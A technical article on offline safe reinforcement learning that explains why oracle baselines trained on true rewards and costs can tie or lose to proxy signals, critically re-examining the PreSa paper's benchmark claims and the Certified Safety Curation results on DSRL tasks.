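# When Proxy Training Signals Beat Ground-Truth Oracles on Safety Benchmarks

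## Why a baseline given the true reward should not lose

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards, such as points in a game or the distance a walking robot covers in each fraction of a second. For many tasks nobody can write down a number that captures what people want, so researchers train agents on weaker signals instead. They may ask people which of two pieces of behaviour is better (a preference label), mark stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, or train a second network, a reward model, to predict such judgements. These are called proxy signals because they differ from the quantity on which researchers finally score the agent. To measure how much worse an agent does with a proxy, researchers commonly train another agent on the true reward and compare the two. The agent with the true reward should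 win. In a fair number of published experiments, including some that test safety, it loses or only draws, and the reason is often unclear.

### Policies, returns and costs

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Chance affects both the agent's actions and their results, so researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many episodes.

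Safety brings in a second number. Each step also carries a cost, zero for harmless behaviour and positive for, say, a collision, and a cost threshold sets the most that an episode may accumulate. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a collection of 38 simulated driving and robot-control tasks, state the problem as follows:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le\kappa$$

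Here π is the policy, R and C are the total reward and total cost of an episode, 𝔼_π is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and κ is the cost threshold. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most κ. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula and calls a policy that meets the constraint "feasible".

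The formula limits expected cost but doesn't reward staying far below the limit. With a threshold of 25, policies with expected costs of 5 and 20 are equally acceptable, and the one with the higher return is better. The limit also applies to cost averaged over episodes. A policy with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 100 in the tenth averages 10, so it meets a threshold of 10.

Tasks differ in scale, so Liu and colleagues report normalised figures. Normalised cost is the episode's cost divided by the threshold, and a policy counts as safe at 1 or below. Normalised return measures a policy's return against the lowest and highest on record for the task. The highest return is only the best result so far, so a new policy can exceed it.

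Most of these safety experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without practising. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, defines the goal as the highest possible cumulative reward when the policy is deployed. This is hard because the recordings do not show what would have followed from actions nobody took, and the agent cannot try them, as Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Many offline algorithms therefore assign low value to actions the data do not cover, which is called pessimism. A simpler approach, behaviour cloning, ignores the reward and trains the policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. It works well if the recordings show an expert.

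The same terms apply to language models. The prompt is the state, the model's response is the action, and the reward is a score for the response, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers usually treat the whole response as a single decision, whereas a robot's action at one step changes the situation it faces at the next.

### What the oracle baseline is for

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the designer's true reward function, which ranks outcomes as the designer would, from the proxy that the agent optimises in practice. An oracle baseline removes the difference by training on the true reward. In research on preferences, the usual method, as *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) describes it, is to train a standard offline algorithm on the same recorded states and actions, with the environment's true rewards in place of the preference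 labels. In other settings, the oracle baseline may receive the true cost or the correct label for every example.

"Oracle" has a second meaning in this literature. In *UBP2* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, the oracle is whoever or whatever supplies the preference labels. An agent that learns from such an oracle is trained on a proxy signal, unlike an oracle baseline, which is given the true reward.

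Researchers include the baseline because a score means little without a reference. Suppose a preference-trained agent earns a return of 90. If an oracle, meaning an agent given the true reward, earns 100 on the same task, then using preference labels lost little return, but if the oracle earns 200, the loss is large. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) argues that true rewards contain strictly more information than preference labels, so the oracle is "an upper bound on the performance" of any method that has only the labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) also run the same algorithm with every reward set to zero. This wrong-reward control indicates how much of the score depends on the reward. They report that the learned policies score between the zero-reward run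 and the oracle "for most tasks".

### From the upper limit to its exceptions

The claim about information holds when a program generates the preference labels from the true rewards, as happens in many of these experiments, sometimes with a little added randomness. Anyone with the true rewards could generate the same labels and run the proxy method on them, so the best method using the true rewards is at least as good as the best method using only the labels. This argument doesn't cover labels from real people, who may respond to things that the reward function leaves out. It also does not guarantee that an oracle baseline will match the proxy method, because the baseline is one particular method chosen by the researchers and may not be the best one.

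A second argument concerns the optimum, and it goes in three steps.

1. Write J(π) for the expected true return of a policy and J* for the highest value that any policy can reach. By definition J(π) ≤ J* for every policy, whatever signal produced it.
2. Suppose the proxy-trained policy has a higher true return than the oracle-trained one. Then J(π_oracle) < J(π_proxy) ≤ J*, so the oracle-trained policy fell short of the optimum.
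3. Researchers do not observe J. They observe a score, which may measure something slightly or very different from J, and which they estimate from a limited number of episodes and training runs.

The measured gap between the two agents is therefore a sum of three parts:

measured gap = [J(π_proxy) − J(π_oracle)] + mismatch + luck

The mismatch is the amount, positive or negative, that the metric's difference from J adds to the gap. The term in brackets is at most J* − J(π_oracle), the amount by which the oracle-trained policy falls short of the optimum.

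Learners often miss the optimum because the recordings may lack the actions that the best policy would take, the networks only approximate the values they are meant to learn, and training stops at some point. So the proxy can win without violating any theorem, though its win does contradict the weaker expectation that the better informed of two imperfect learners will end up closer to the optimum.

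On a safety task, J* limits the return of feasible policies only. An infeasible policy can exceed it, just as a delivery van that ignores the speed limit can make more deliveries than the best law-abiding van, however well the law-abiding one was trained. If both policies are feasible, the one with the higher return is better. If only one is feasible, that one is better. If neither is feasible, the formula does not rank them, although a published table will still show a pair of numbers for each that readers may compare.

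### Five explanations

The true difference is positive only if the oracle-trained policy fell short, either because the researchers gave it a poor algorithm or too little tuning, or because the true reward is harder to learn from than the proxy. The difference is close to zero if the task hardly depends on the training signal, and then a small mismatch or a little luck determines which agent scores higher. These five explanations each need a separate test, and several may hold at once.

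*The reward barely affects benchmark results.* If every recorded driver keeps to the lane and stops at red lights, an agent trained on random rewards will drive about as well as one trained on the true reward, since both mostly copy the drivers. Zhou and Biyik write that when the data consist solely of expert demonstrations, the reward has little effect on offline algorithms, which behave much like behaviour cloning. According to *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the reward matters more when the recorded behaviour varies widely or comes from several different tasks. This explains a draw better than a clear loss, because it removes the oracle's advantage without putting the oracle at a disadvantage.

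*The metric scores something other than what the oracle was told to optimise.* For example, if a warehouse robot is trained to move as many boxes as possible within a collision limit, but the league table ranks robots by fewest collisions, a robot that hardly moves can come first. Real mismatches are usually less obvious. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, write the standard objective with discounting, which gives later rewards and costs less weight, but score agents on the benchmark's undiscounted totals. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% of an immediate one, so the best policy for the discounted objective may not have the highest undiscounted total. Averaging can also hide a broken limit. Liu and colleagues average each method's results over three thresholds, so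 a method with normalised costs of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.8 would average 0.9 and count as safe, despite exceeding one of the three limits.

*The oracle baseline is weak, untuned or built on a different algorithm.* A team may spend a month tuning its preference-trained agent but run the true-reward agent only once, with default settings. A difference in algorithm is less visible but also distorts the comparison, because the gap between the proxy method and the oracle baseline then reflects the algorithms as well as the signals, and the published scores cannot separate the two. A matched comparison avoids this by changing only the training signal and keeping the algorithm, data and tuning effort the same. A baseline can also fail to use the true rewards it is given. Behaviour cloning ignores the rewards in its dataset, so its score is not an upper limit on what a proxy method can achieve.

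*The proxy is easier to learn from.* If a maze gives one point at the exit, an agent that can plan only three steps ahead learns sooner from hints of "warmer" and "colder" than from the reward at the exit. Reward shaping uses this effect by changing a reward to make a task easier to learn, ideally without changing the best policy. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between using a reward to evaluate behaviour and using it to guide learning. The reward that best expresses the designer's goal may not be the best guide. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that agents with limited planning, memory or models of their surroundings should often train on a reward that differs from the designer's. Bratman and colleagues also list two results showing that the best guiding reward from a set that includes the true reward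 never does worse than the true reward, and does no better if the agent has no limits.

This is the only one of the five explanations that credits the proxy itself, and it deserves some caution because the guarantee covers only the best guiding reward in the set. A reward learned from preference labels may be far from the best. *UBP2* points out that comparisons cannot uniquely identify the true reward, because many reward functions imply the same comparisons. For instance, adding one point to the reward at every step changes no comparison between stretches of equal length. Some of the rewards that fit the labels may be easier to learn from than the true one, but others may be worse. If an episode can end early, that extra point per step can teach an agent to prolong it.

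*The gap can arise by chance.* If each agent trains three times from different random starting points, one bad run can pull the oracle's average below the proxy's. Liu and colleagues use three training runs per setting, with 20 test episodes each. Papers also report many tasks at once. Two equally good methods will each come out ahead on roughly half of them, so the proxy will almost certainly win somewhere in a large table.

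### Beating, matching and nearly matching

A proxy-trained agent *beats* the oracle baseline if its score is higher by more than the variation between training runs. It *matches* the baseline if the difference is within that variation, and *nearly matches* it if its score is reliably but only slightly lower. A near match is what one would hope for from a good proxy and needs no special explanation. A match shows that the algorithm gained nothing measurable from the extra information in the true reward, perhaps because the task did not need it. Only a result that beats the baseline conflicts with the idea that the baseline is an upper limit.

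Papers often fail to distinguish the three. Gong and colleagues write that their method "matches or exceeds" baselines that had true rewards and costs, which combines two claims and refers only to safety, not return. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* reports that its method "sometimes even competes with the oracle". The method scored higher than the oracle on one of nine datasets and lower on the other eight, and its total score was about 8% lower. Its 4.8-point lead on the one dataset is better described as a match, because its own scores there had a reported spread of 6.1.

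A method can also fall slightly short of an oracle on average and still beat it on individual tests. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained language models with correct reward labels for only a fifth of the responses and predicted labels for the rest. The larger of their two main models averaged 97.3% of the oracle's score but beat the oracle on some tests, so they call the oracle a "reference rather than a per-benchmark upper bound". Most of that 97.3% did not depend on the predicted labels. A run that discarded the unlabelled responses reached 95.6% of the oracle's score, so the predicted labels closed about two fifths of the remaining gap. A proxy can therefore come within a few per cent of an oracle either because the proxy is good or because almost any method would come that close.

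## Preferences and safety labels against true rewards and costs: the PreSa result

PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment) trains an agent on comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, with no access to rewards or costs. In the December 2025 paper that introduced it, Gong and colleagues claim that it outperforms methods trained on the true rewards and costs. Their full results support a narrower claim, that PreSa meets the cost limit on as many tasks as the safest of three older baselines and earns about the same return on tasks where both are safe. The comparison left out stronger methods trained on the true rewards and costs, and PreSa does worse than those.

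### The benchmark and its baselines

The experiments use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a 38-task benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Twenty-one tasks come from SafetyGym, where simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, or run without exceeding a speed limit. Eight come from BulletGym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes. Nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assigns a cost to collisions, speeding and leaving the road.

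To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms in the simulators, varied the cost threshold during training, and recorded the episodes. For MetaDrive, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. They then removed episodes whose total reward and cost were too similar to those of many others, which left more than 75,000 episodes. The recordings therefore mix timid, competent and reckless behaviour, and an agent that copies all of it will usually exceed the cost limit.

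In symbols, normalised return and normalised cost are

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

R_π and C_π are the policy's total reward and cost per episode, r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest recorded returns, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the threshold κ is zero. The thresholds are 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. Each published score is an average over 180 episodes, from three thresholds, three training runs per threshold and 20 test episodes per run.

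Gong and colleagues group three baselines under the heading of ground-truth rewards and costs, but the three use very different amounts of that information.

- BC-All is behaviour cloning on every recorded episode. It uses neither rewards nor costs.
- BC-Safe discards the episodes whose total cost exceeds the threshold and clones the rest. It uses the true cost and ignores the reward.
- CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, uses both. It is a network of the kind behind language models, and it predicts the next action from the recent history together with a target return and a target cost. At test time the researchers ask it for a high return at the permitted cost.

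Only CDT is an oracle baseline for the whole task. BC-Safe is one for safety alone.

### How PreSa trains a policy

Gong and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of short segments from the recorded episodes. A program marks the segment with the higher total reward in each pair as preferred, and uses the true cost of each of the 20,000 segments to mark it as safe or unsafe. A full-label method therefore has all the information that PreSa has.

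Training has two stages. Behaviour cloning on the recorded segments first produces a reference policy, π_ref. The second stage adjusts a new policy, π_θ, using a score for each segment σ:

$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The score is positive if the new policy makes the segment's actions more likely than the reference policy did, and negative if it makes them less likely. The constant β sets the scale, and γ is the discount factor.

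The preference loss, which comes from an earlier method called contrastive preference learning, pushes the score of the preferred segment σ⁺ above that of the other segment σ⁻:

$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\frac{e^{\psi(\sigma^+)}}{e^{\psi(\sigma^+)}+e^{\psi(\sigma^-)}}$$

(In this loss, a separate constant α takes the place of β.) The safety part treats the score as a classifier. With y = +1 for a safe segment, y = −1 for an unsafe one and z for the average score of all segments, the probability of the correct label is

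$$p(\sigma)=\text{sigmoid}\big(y\,(\psi(\sigma)-z)\big)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To raise p, the policy must make the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely. PreSa requires the average of p to reach a target δ, set at 0.95 for BulletGym and 0.9 for SafetyGym. Leaving out some weights that correct for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments, the full objective is

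$$\min_\theta\max_{\nu\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{pref}}]+\nu\,\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier ν sets the penalty for missing the safety target. If the average of p is 0.80 and the target is 0.95, the shortfall of 0.15 raises ν, and training gives more weight to safety. Once the average passes the target, ν falls and training gives more weight to the preferences.

This procedure never estimates an episode's cost. The constraint applies to how the policy treats recorded segments, and only the labels connect it to the benchmark's cost limit. Gong and colleagues prove a bound on how far the safety score can differ between their sample and new segments from the same source. They present the bound as assurance that a policy will stay safe in use, but it does not cover situations that a trained agent reaches and the recorded agents did not.

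### Segment labels are stricter than the task, and sometimes looser

The benchmark limits the cost of a whole episode, but PreSa needs a safety label for each segment, so Gong and colleagues scale the limit down in proportion to the segment's length. For example, if a warehouse robot works in episodes of 200 steps with a cost limit of 20, a segment of 50 steps is a quarter of an episode and has a limit of 5.

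An episode whose four segments cost 0, 0, 12 and 0 has a total cost of 12, well within the episode limit of 20, but its third segment gets an unsafe label because it exceeds the segment limit of 5. A policy that keeps every segment within 5 also keeps the episode within 20, as Gong and colleagues intend, but many policies that satisfy the episode limit would fail a segment. An agent trained on these labels learns to avoid a short, high-cost manoeuvre even when the task allows it and the reward would justify it.

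The scaling may be harsher than this example suggests. Gong and colleagues divide by the maximum episode length "in each domain". If a domain means a whole suite, tasks with short episodes get very tight limits. In BulletGym, episodes last at most 100 steps in BallRun and 500 in AntCircle. At a threshold of 10, dividing by 500 would give a 64-step BallRun segment a limit of 1.28, instead of the 6.4 it would get from BallRun's own maximum.

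Segment labels can also mark risky behaviour as safe. If the robot's four segments have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 24, the episode breaks the limit but three of its segments count as safe, including the one in which the robot steers towards the shelves it is about to hit. BC-Safe would discard the whole episode, but BC-Safe-Seg, a baseline in the PreSa paper that clones safe segments, would copy three quarters of it. This may be why BC-Safe-Seg breaks the cost limit more often than BC-Safe, although it also trains on less data, which could be another reason.

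### Seventeen tasks or thirty-eight

The main results table in the PreSa paper covers 17 of the 38 tasks. For the ten SafetyGym tasks in that table, the paper reports an average cost of 0.78 for PreSa, but the ten rows actually average 0.89. Both figures are under the limit. The appendix covers all 21 SafetyGym tasks, and there PreSa's average cost is 1.23, which is over the limit, compared with 0.75 for BC-Safe.

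The difference comes from the tasks that the shorter table omits. PreSa's four highest costs in the benchmark, from 2.86 to 5.89 times the threshold, are all on tasks that appear only in the appendix. The selection also makes BC-Safe look worse in MetaDrive, where its average cost is 1.2 on the three selected tasks and 0.58 on all nine. Liu and colleagues had picked the same three MetaDrive tasks for their own main table in 2023, so the choice need not have been self-serving. Still, the shorter table gives the wrong impression of which method is safer on average.

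A count of tasks on which each method's average cost stays within the limit is kinder to PreSa:

| Method | What it trains on | Safe tasks (of 38) | Return, SafetyGym | Return, BulletGym | Return, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | recorded actions only | 7 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| BC-Safe | episodes within the true cost limit | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| CDT | true rewards and costs | 21 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
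| BC-Safe-Seg | segments labelled safe | 21 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | rewards and costs learned from feedback | 11 or 12 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Binary Alignment | one label for "safe and preferred" | 28 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| PreSa | preferences and safety labels | 31 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The returns are normalised averages over all the tasks in a suite, safe or not. The count for Safe-RLHF (CDT) is uncertain because one of its costs rounds to 1.0.

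PreSa and BC-Safe are each safe on 31 tasks, though not the same 31. Gong and colleagues report that PreSa learned the most safe policies of any method in BulletGym, where it is safe on seven tasks and BC-Safe is safe on six. One of BC-Safe's two failures there has a cost of 1.09, close enough to the limit that another set of training runs could reverse the result.

On the 26 tasks where PreSa and BC-Safe are both safe, PreSa has the higher return on 14, BC-Safe has the higher return on nine, and three are tied. Both average 0.32. PreSa's advantage is concentrated in MetaDrive, where it averages 0.33 against BC-Safe's 0.18 on the eight tasks where both are safe. Outside MetaDrive, PreSa has the higher return on seven such tasks, but by 0.03 or less on six of them, and it averages 0.39 against 0.56 on the five in BulletGym. PreSa therefore matches a baseline that doesn't use the reward, which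 is respectable for safety but surprising for return, since half of PreSa's training signal is about reward.

PreSa is safe on ten more tasks than CDT. But on the 18 tasks where both are safe, CDT gets a higher reward on 15, and its average reward is 0.48, compared with 0.36 for PreSa.

The table also contains two comparisons in which the algorithm stays roughly the same and the signal changes. Behaviour cloning passes 31 tasks when trained on safe episodes and 21 when trained on safe segments. CDT passes 21 tasks with the true rewards and costs, and 11 or 12 with rewards and costs learned from feedback. Neither comparison is perfectly matched, because the amount of data also differs, but in both the algorithm passes about ten fewer tasks with the weaker signal. This suggests that PreSa owes its good safety record to its algorithm, which makes up for the weaker labels.

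### The full-label methods that were missing

The scores for BC-All, BC-Safe and CDT in the PreSa paper almost certainly come from Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper. All 18 suite averages and nearly all the individual scores are identical to two decimal places. Retraining from new random starting points would not reproduce them so exactly. Gong and colleagues do not say whether they copied or reran the baselines.

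Copying published scores is reasonable when the test protocol is the same, but it has two consequences. Many papers end up comparing against a single set of training runs, which may have been lucky or unlucky. The new method may also get tuning that the old ones never had. Liu and colleagues ran CDT with the same settings on all tasks, whereas Gong and colleagues chose separate settings for SafetyGym and BulletGym. When Gong and colleagues tested 13 alternatives on BulletGym, changing one setting at a time, every alternative raised the average cost above the limit, while the published settings kept it below. *Certified Safety Curation* avoids this problem by retraining CDT in the same codebase as its rivals, at matched cost limits.

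 *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) appeared after PreSa, however, so Gong and colleagues could not have used its scores.

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham could have used TraC, the full-label method they published a year before PreSa in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024). It is the closest available method to PreSa that uses true labels. TraC uses the true costs and returns to sort recorded episodes into desirable ones, which are safe and earn a high return, and undesirable ones, which include all unsafe episodes and, in SafetyGym, the safe ones with low returns. It then trains a policy to tell the two groups apart, using nearly the same score as PreSa, a network of the same size, and the same first stage of behaviour cloning.

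TraC is safe on 34 of the 38 tasks, three more than PreSa. Its average return is 0.40 against PreSa's 0.25 in SafetyGym, 0.61 against 0.41 in BulletGym, and 0.53 against 0.32 in MetaDrive, and its return is higher on nearly all of the 30 tasks where both are safe. The PreSa paper cites TraC as related work but does not include it in the comparison. If it had, its claim that PreSa outperforms methods with ground truth would have failed on both safety and return.

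Newer full-label methods widen the gap. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) presents BCRL, which tracks the remaining cost allowance and rules out actions whose expected future cost would exceed it. Kumar also co-authored PreSa. Under the same protocol of three thresholds and three training runs, BCRL is safe on all 38 tasks, with average returns of 0.38, 0.58 and 0.69 in the three suites. The paper also reports scores for CAPS, a full-label method from 2025, which has an average cost within the limit and a higher average return than PreSa in every suite.

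Other 2026 results on DSRL are harder to compare because their cost thresholds differ. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a threshold of 10 for every task, while *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10 in SafetyGym and 5 elsewhere. A BulletGym agent that always incurs a cost of 8 per episode would therefore pass in the first paper, with a normalised cost of 0.8, and fail in the second, with 1.6. Averaged over the original thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised cost would be 0.47.

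### What PreSa does achieve

PreSa trains on far less information than the methods given true rewards and costs. A comparison shows which segment earned more but not by how much, and a safety label doesn't give the size of a cost. PreSa still passes 31 tasks, which is a good result and much better than the 11 or 12 passed by Safe-RLHF (CDT), which learns separate models of reward and cost before training the policy. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in such models build up over long episodes, and that training the policy directly avoids this. The gap in their table is consistent with that argument.

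PreSa also needs fewer labels than the main experiment used. In BulletGym, the average cost was 0.84 with 2,000 pairs and 0.81 with 10,000, and the return was almost the same. With 500 pairs the cost was 1.09, just over the limit, and with 100 pairs it was 2.01.

Gong and colleagues then tested PreSa with wrong labels on four BulletGym tasks by flipping some labels at random. PreSa stayed safe on all four tasks with 10% of the safety labels flipped, on three with 20%, and on two with 30%. Flipping preferences did less damage to safety. Even with 30% flipped, PreSa stayed safe on all four tasks, though its return on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18. On BallRun the return hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.20, so the preferences seem to contribute little there.

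The claim that PreSa consistently beats the other methods under noise is too strong. With 30% of safety labels flipped, Binary Alignment was safe on three of the four tasks, while PreSa was safe on two. On BallRun, Binary Alignment's cost fell from 4.79 with clean labels to 0.04 when 10% of the safety labels were flipped. Binary Alignment was therefore probably unstable or badly tuned to begin with, so beating it with clean labels is weak evidence for PreSa.

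In the last experiment, Gong and colleagues collected feedback from real people on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People compared pairs of drives on how well the car completed the task, marked each drive as safe or unsafe, and separately gave a general preference that took both into account. For the final scores, people did separate evaluations without knowing which method had produced each drive. They judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe on average, against 77% for an agent trained on the general preferences and 63% for Safe-RLHF (CDT). PreSa also did better than both on task completion.

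At the intersection, PreSa scored 87% and the general-preference agent 80%, a difference of about two drives in 30 (ten from each of three training runs). The experiment gives some support to asking about safety separately. It cannot show that a proxy beats the truth, because there was no true reward or cost to train an oracle baseline on. PreSa is meant for situations like this one, where TraC, CDT and BCRL could not run unless someone first wrote down a reward and a cost.

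### How a pass mark favours cautious agents

The best evidence for PreSa over CDT is the number of tasks on which each is safe, 31 for PreSa and 21 for CDT. These counts depend heavily on where the safety threshold is set and how close to it an agent tries to get.

In many of these tasks, an agent can get a higher return by incurring a higher cost. Liu and colleagues find this pattern most clearly in BulletGym and the speed-limit tasks. The ideal agent would use its whole cost allowance, so its expected normalised cost would be exactly 1. But researchers measure cost over a limited number of episodes, so about half of the time the agent's measured cost would exceed 1 and it would fail.

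Suppose the measured cost varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 38 tasks, an agent that aims for exactly 1 would pass about 19. An agent that aims for 0.8 would pass about 37, because it would fail only when the measurement was more than two standard deviations too high. The second agent looks almost twice as safe, although both keep their expected cost within the limit on every task and the first earns more reward.

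CDT resembles the first agent more than PreSa does. Nine of its 17 failures exceed the cost limit by less than 35%, and its highest average cost on any task is 2.53. PreSa fails only seven tasks, but it exceeds the limit by over 85% on six of them, and on four its average cost is higher than CDT's worst. If the limit were 1.35 instead of 1, BC-Safe would pass 34 tasks, PreSa 32 and CDT 30, so PreSa's lead over CDT would shrink from ten tasks to two. This doesn't make 1.35 a better standard, and a company that puts robots near people may well want the extra margin. But that margin should be built into the limit, so that every method can be trained to respect it.

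The count also doesn't measure how much of the task an agent performs. Binary Alignment passes 28 tasks, seven more than CDT, with an average return of 0.03 in SafetyGym and zero in MetaDrive. The same can happen with true labels. CPQ, a full-label method in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, passes all nine MetaDrive tasks with an average return of −0.06, slightly below the worst return on record.

PreSa is itself cautious, as its scores at each threshold show. On the BulletGym task BallCircle, with an allowance of 40, it incurs a cost of about 3 and earns a return of 0.29. Averaged over the three thresholds, BC-Safe uses about two thirds of the allowance on that task and earns 0.52, against PreSa's 0.22. Both pass, so they are equal in the count.

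On DroneCircle, PreSa counts as safe on average even though it exceeds the strictest cost threshold. Its normalised costs are 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29 at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, for an average of 0.72. Multiplying each by its threshold gives actual costs of about 13, 11 and 12, so the agent behaves in nearly the same way whatever the limit. It passes because the other two thresholds are loose.

A later experiment suggests that weaker labels can themselves produce this kind of caution. *DexDICE* (2026) tests CDT and TraC on a revised version of the 38 tasks, with pseudo-labels in place of the recorded rewards and costs. Both methods become safer but lose a substantial part of their return. A ranking based only on the number of safe tasks would therefore favor the weaker labels.

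## Learned safety scores that work better than exact costs

A learned safety score can produce a safer agent than the exact cost function that generated its labels. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming applied the same training rule to both signals on nine DSRL tasks, and the learned score led to a lower cost on every one. Most of that gap seems to come from the rule, which makes poor use of exact costs. When each signal was instead used to select whole episodes for cloning, it produced safe policies on 12 of 15 tasks. Research on agents that learn a cost function while they practise has found that a proxy can also beat exact costs on safety by counting some harmless behaviour as unsafe, which keeps the agent further below the limit than necessary.

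### From comparisons to a training set

Haroon and Fleming draw 1,000 pairs of 30-step segments for each task and mark the segment with the lower total cost in each pair as safer. They train a network, V, that takes only the state as input, not the action. The loss has the same form as PreSa's preference loss, but here a segment's score is the sum of V over its 30 states. Training raises V in states typical of safer segments and lowers it in the rest. An episode's score is the average of V over all its states.

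The benchmark's own cost function determines the result of every comparison, so if the learned score does better than the exact costs, the reason must be how training uses each signal.

Next, Haroon and Fleming pick 200 episodes at random and label each with one bit that records whether its total cost exceeded the limit, which is 20 for speed-limit tasks and 25 for navigation. These labels determine how many of the top-scoring episodes to keep. The procedure first tests the top 15%, which contains about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. If few enough of those are unsafe, it tests the top 20%, and it continues in steps of 5 percentage points until a test fails. It then keeps the largest selection that passed. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe. If the top 15% fails, the procedure issues no certificate and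 keeps a smaller share of episodes, based on a cautious estimate of how many in the dataset are safe. Haroon and Fleming then train the policy by behaviour cloning on the selected episodes.

Only four of the 15 tasks received a certificate in the main experiment. The certificate also covers the recordings, not the policy cloned from them. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20.

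### Exact costs in the same training rule

The usual alternative to selecting episodes is advantage-weighted regression, which clones all the recordings but gives some steps more weight than others:

$$w(s,a)=\exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

The advantage A is positive if the outcome of an action is better than expected according to V, and negative if it is worse. The constant β sets how sharply the weights differ. Haroon and Fleming set β to 0.1 and capped the weights at 20.

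They trained policies this way with the learned V, then replaced V with each of two oracles. One was the exact cost of each step, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The other was the exact future cost, discounted by 0.99 per step. Each cell in the table below gives the return, then the cost. The last column comes from a further experiment that used the true costs in a different rule.

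| Task (cost limit) | Learned V | Exact step cost | Exact future cost | True costs, different rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (20) | 544 / 0 | 2721 / 235 | 2734 / 297 | 1889 / 0 |
| Walker2d (20) | 2724 / 7 | 2699 / 24 | 2684 / 50 | 2683 / 0 |
| Ant (20) | 2293 / 0 | 2929 / 169 | 2948 / 251 | 2881 / 5 |
| Hopper (20) | 76 / 18 | 817 / 85 | 968 / 64 | 370 / 14 |
| Swimmer (20) | 15 / 1 | 99 / 19 | 92 / 56 | 89 / 32 |
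| CarGoal1 (25) | 10.2 / 14.0 | 16.2 / 22.9 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 17.3 / 19.0 |
| CarGoal2 (25) | 6.3 / 29.4 | 7.7 / 37.7 | 8.1 / 35.7 | 9.7 / 39.5 |
| PointGoal1 (25) | 13.7 / 22.1 | 18.4 / 35.0 | 18.1 / 32.8 | 19.1 / 31.5 |
| PointGoal2 (25) | 6.7 / 50.0 | 15.4 / 83.7 | 14.5 / 73.6 | 12.2 / 49.6 |

The learned V kept the cost within the limit on seven tasks, compared with two for the exact step cost and one for the exact future cost.

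Haroon and Fleming attribute this to the learned score spreading rare costs to neighbouring states. Suppose a robot skids towards a shelf for three steps and hits it on the fourth. The exact costs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so they don't change until the collision. The learned score, V, might be 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −1, so it worsens during the skid. The 1,000 comparisons cover only 1.4% to 4.2% of the recorded states, so the network has to estimate the rest from similar states, and it gives low values to those near a hazard. On all nine tasks, V fell as a violation approached.

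The explanation fits the exact step cost, but it fits the exact future cost less well, because that signal also gives advance warning. At a discount of 0.99, a collision 20 steps ahead still counts for 82% of an immediate one. Yet this oracle led to a higher cost than the learned V on every task, possibly because the future cost of a recorded state depends on what that particular agent did next. Two robots in nearly the same position get very different values if only one later crashes, whereas a network that takes only the state as input would give them similar values.

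### A better signal or an unsuitable rule

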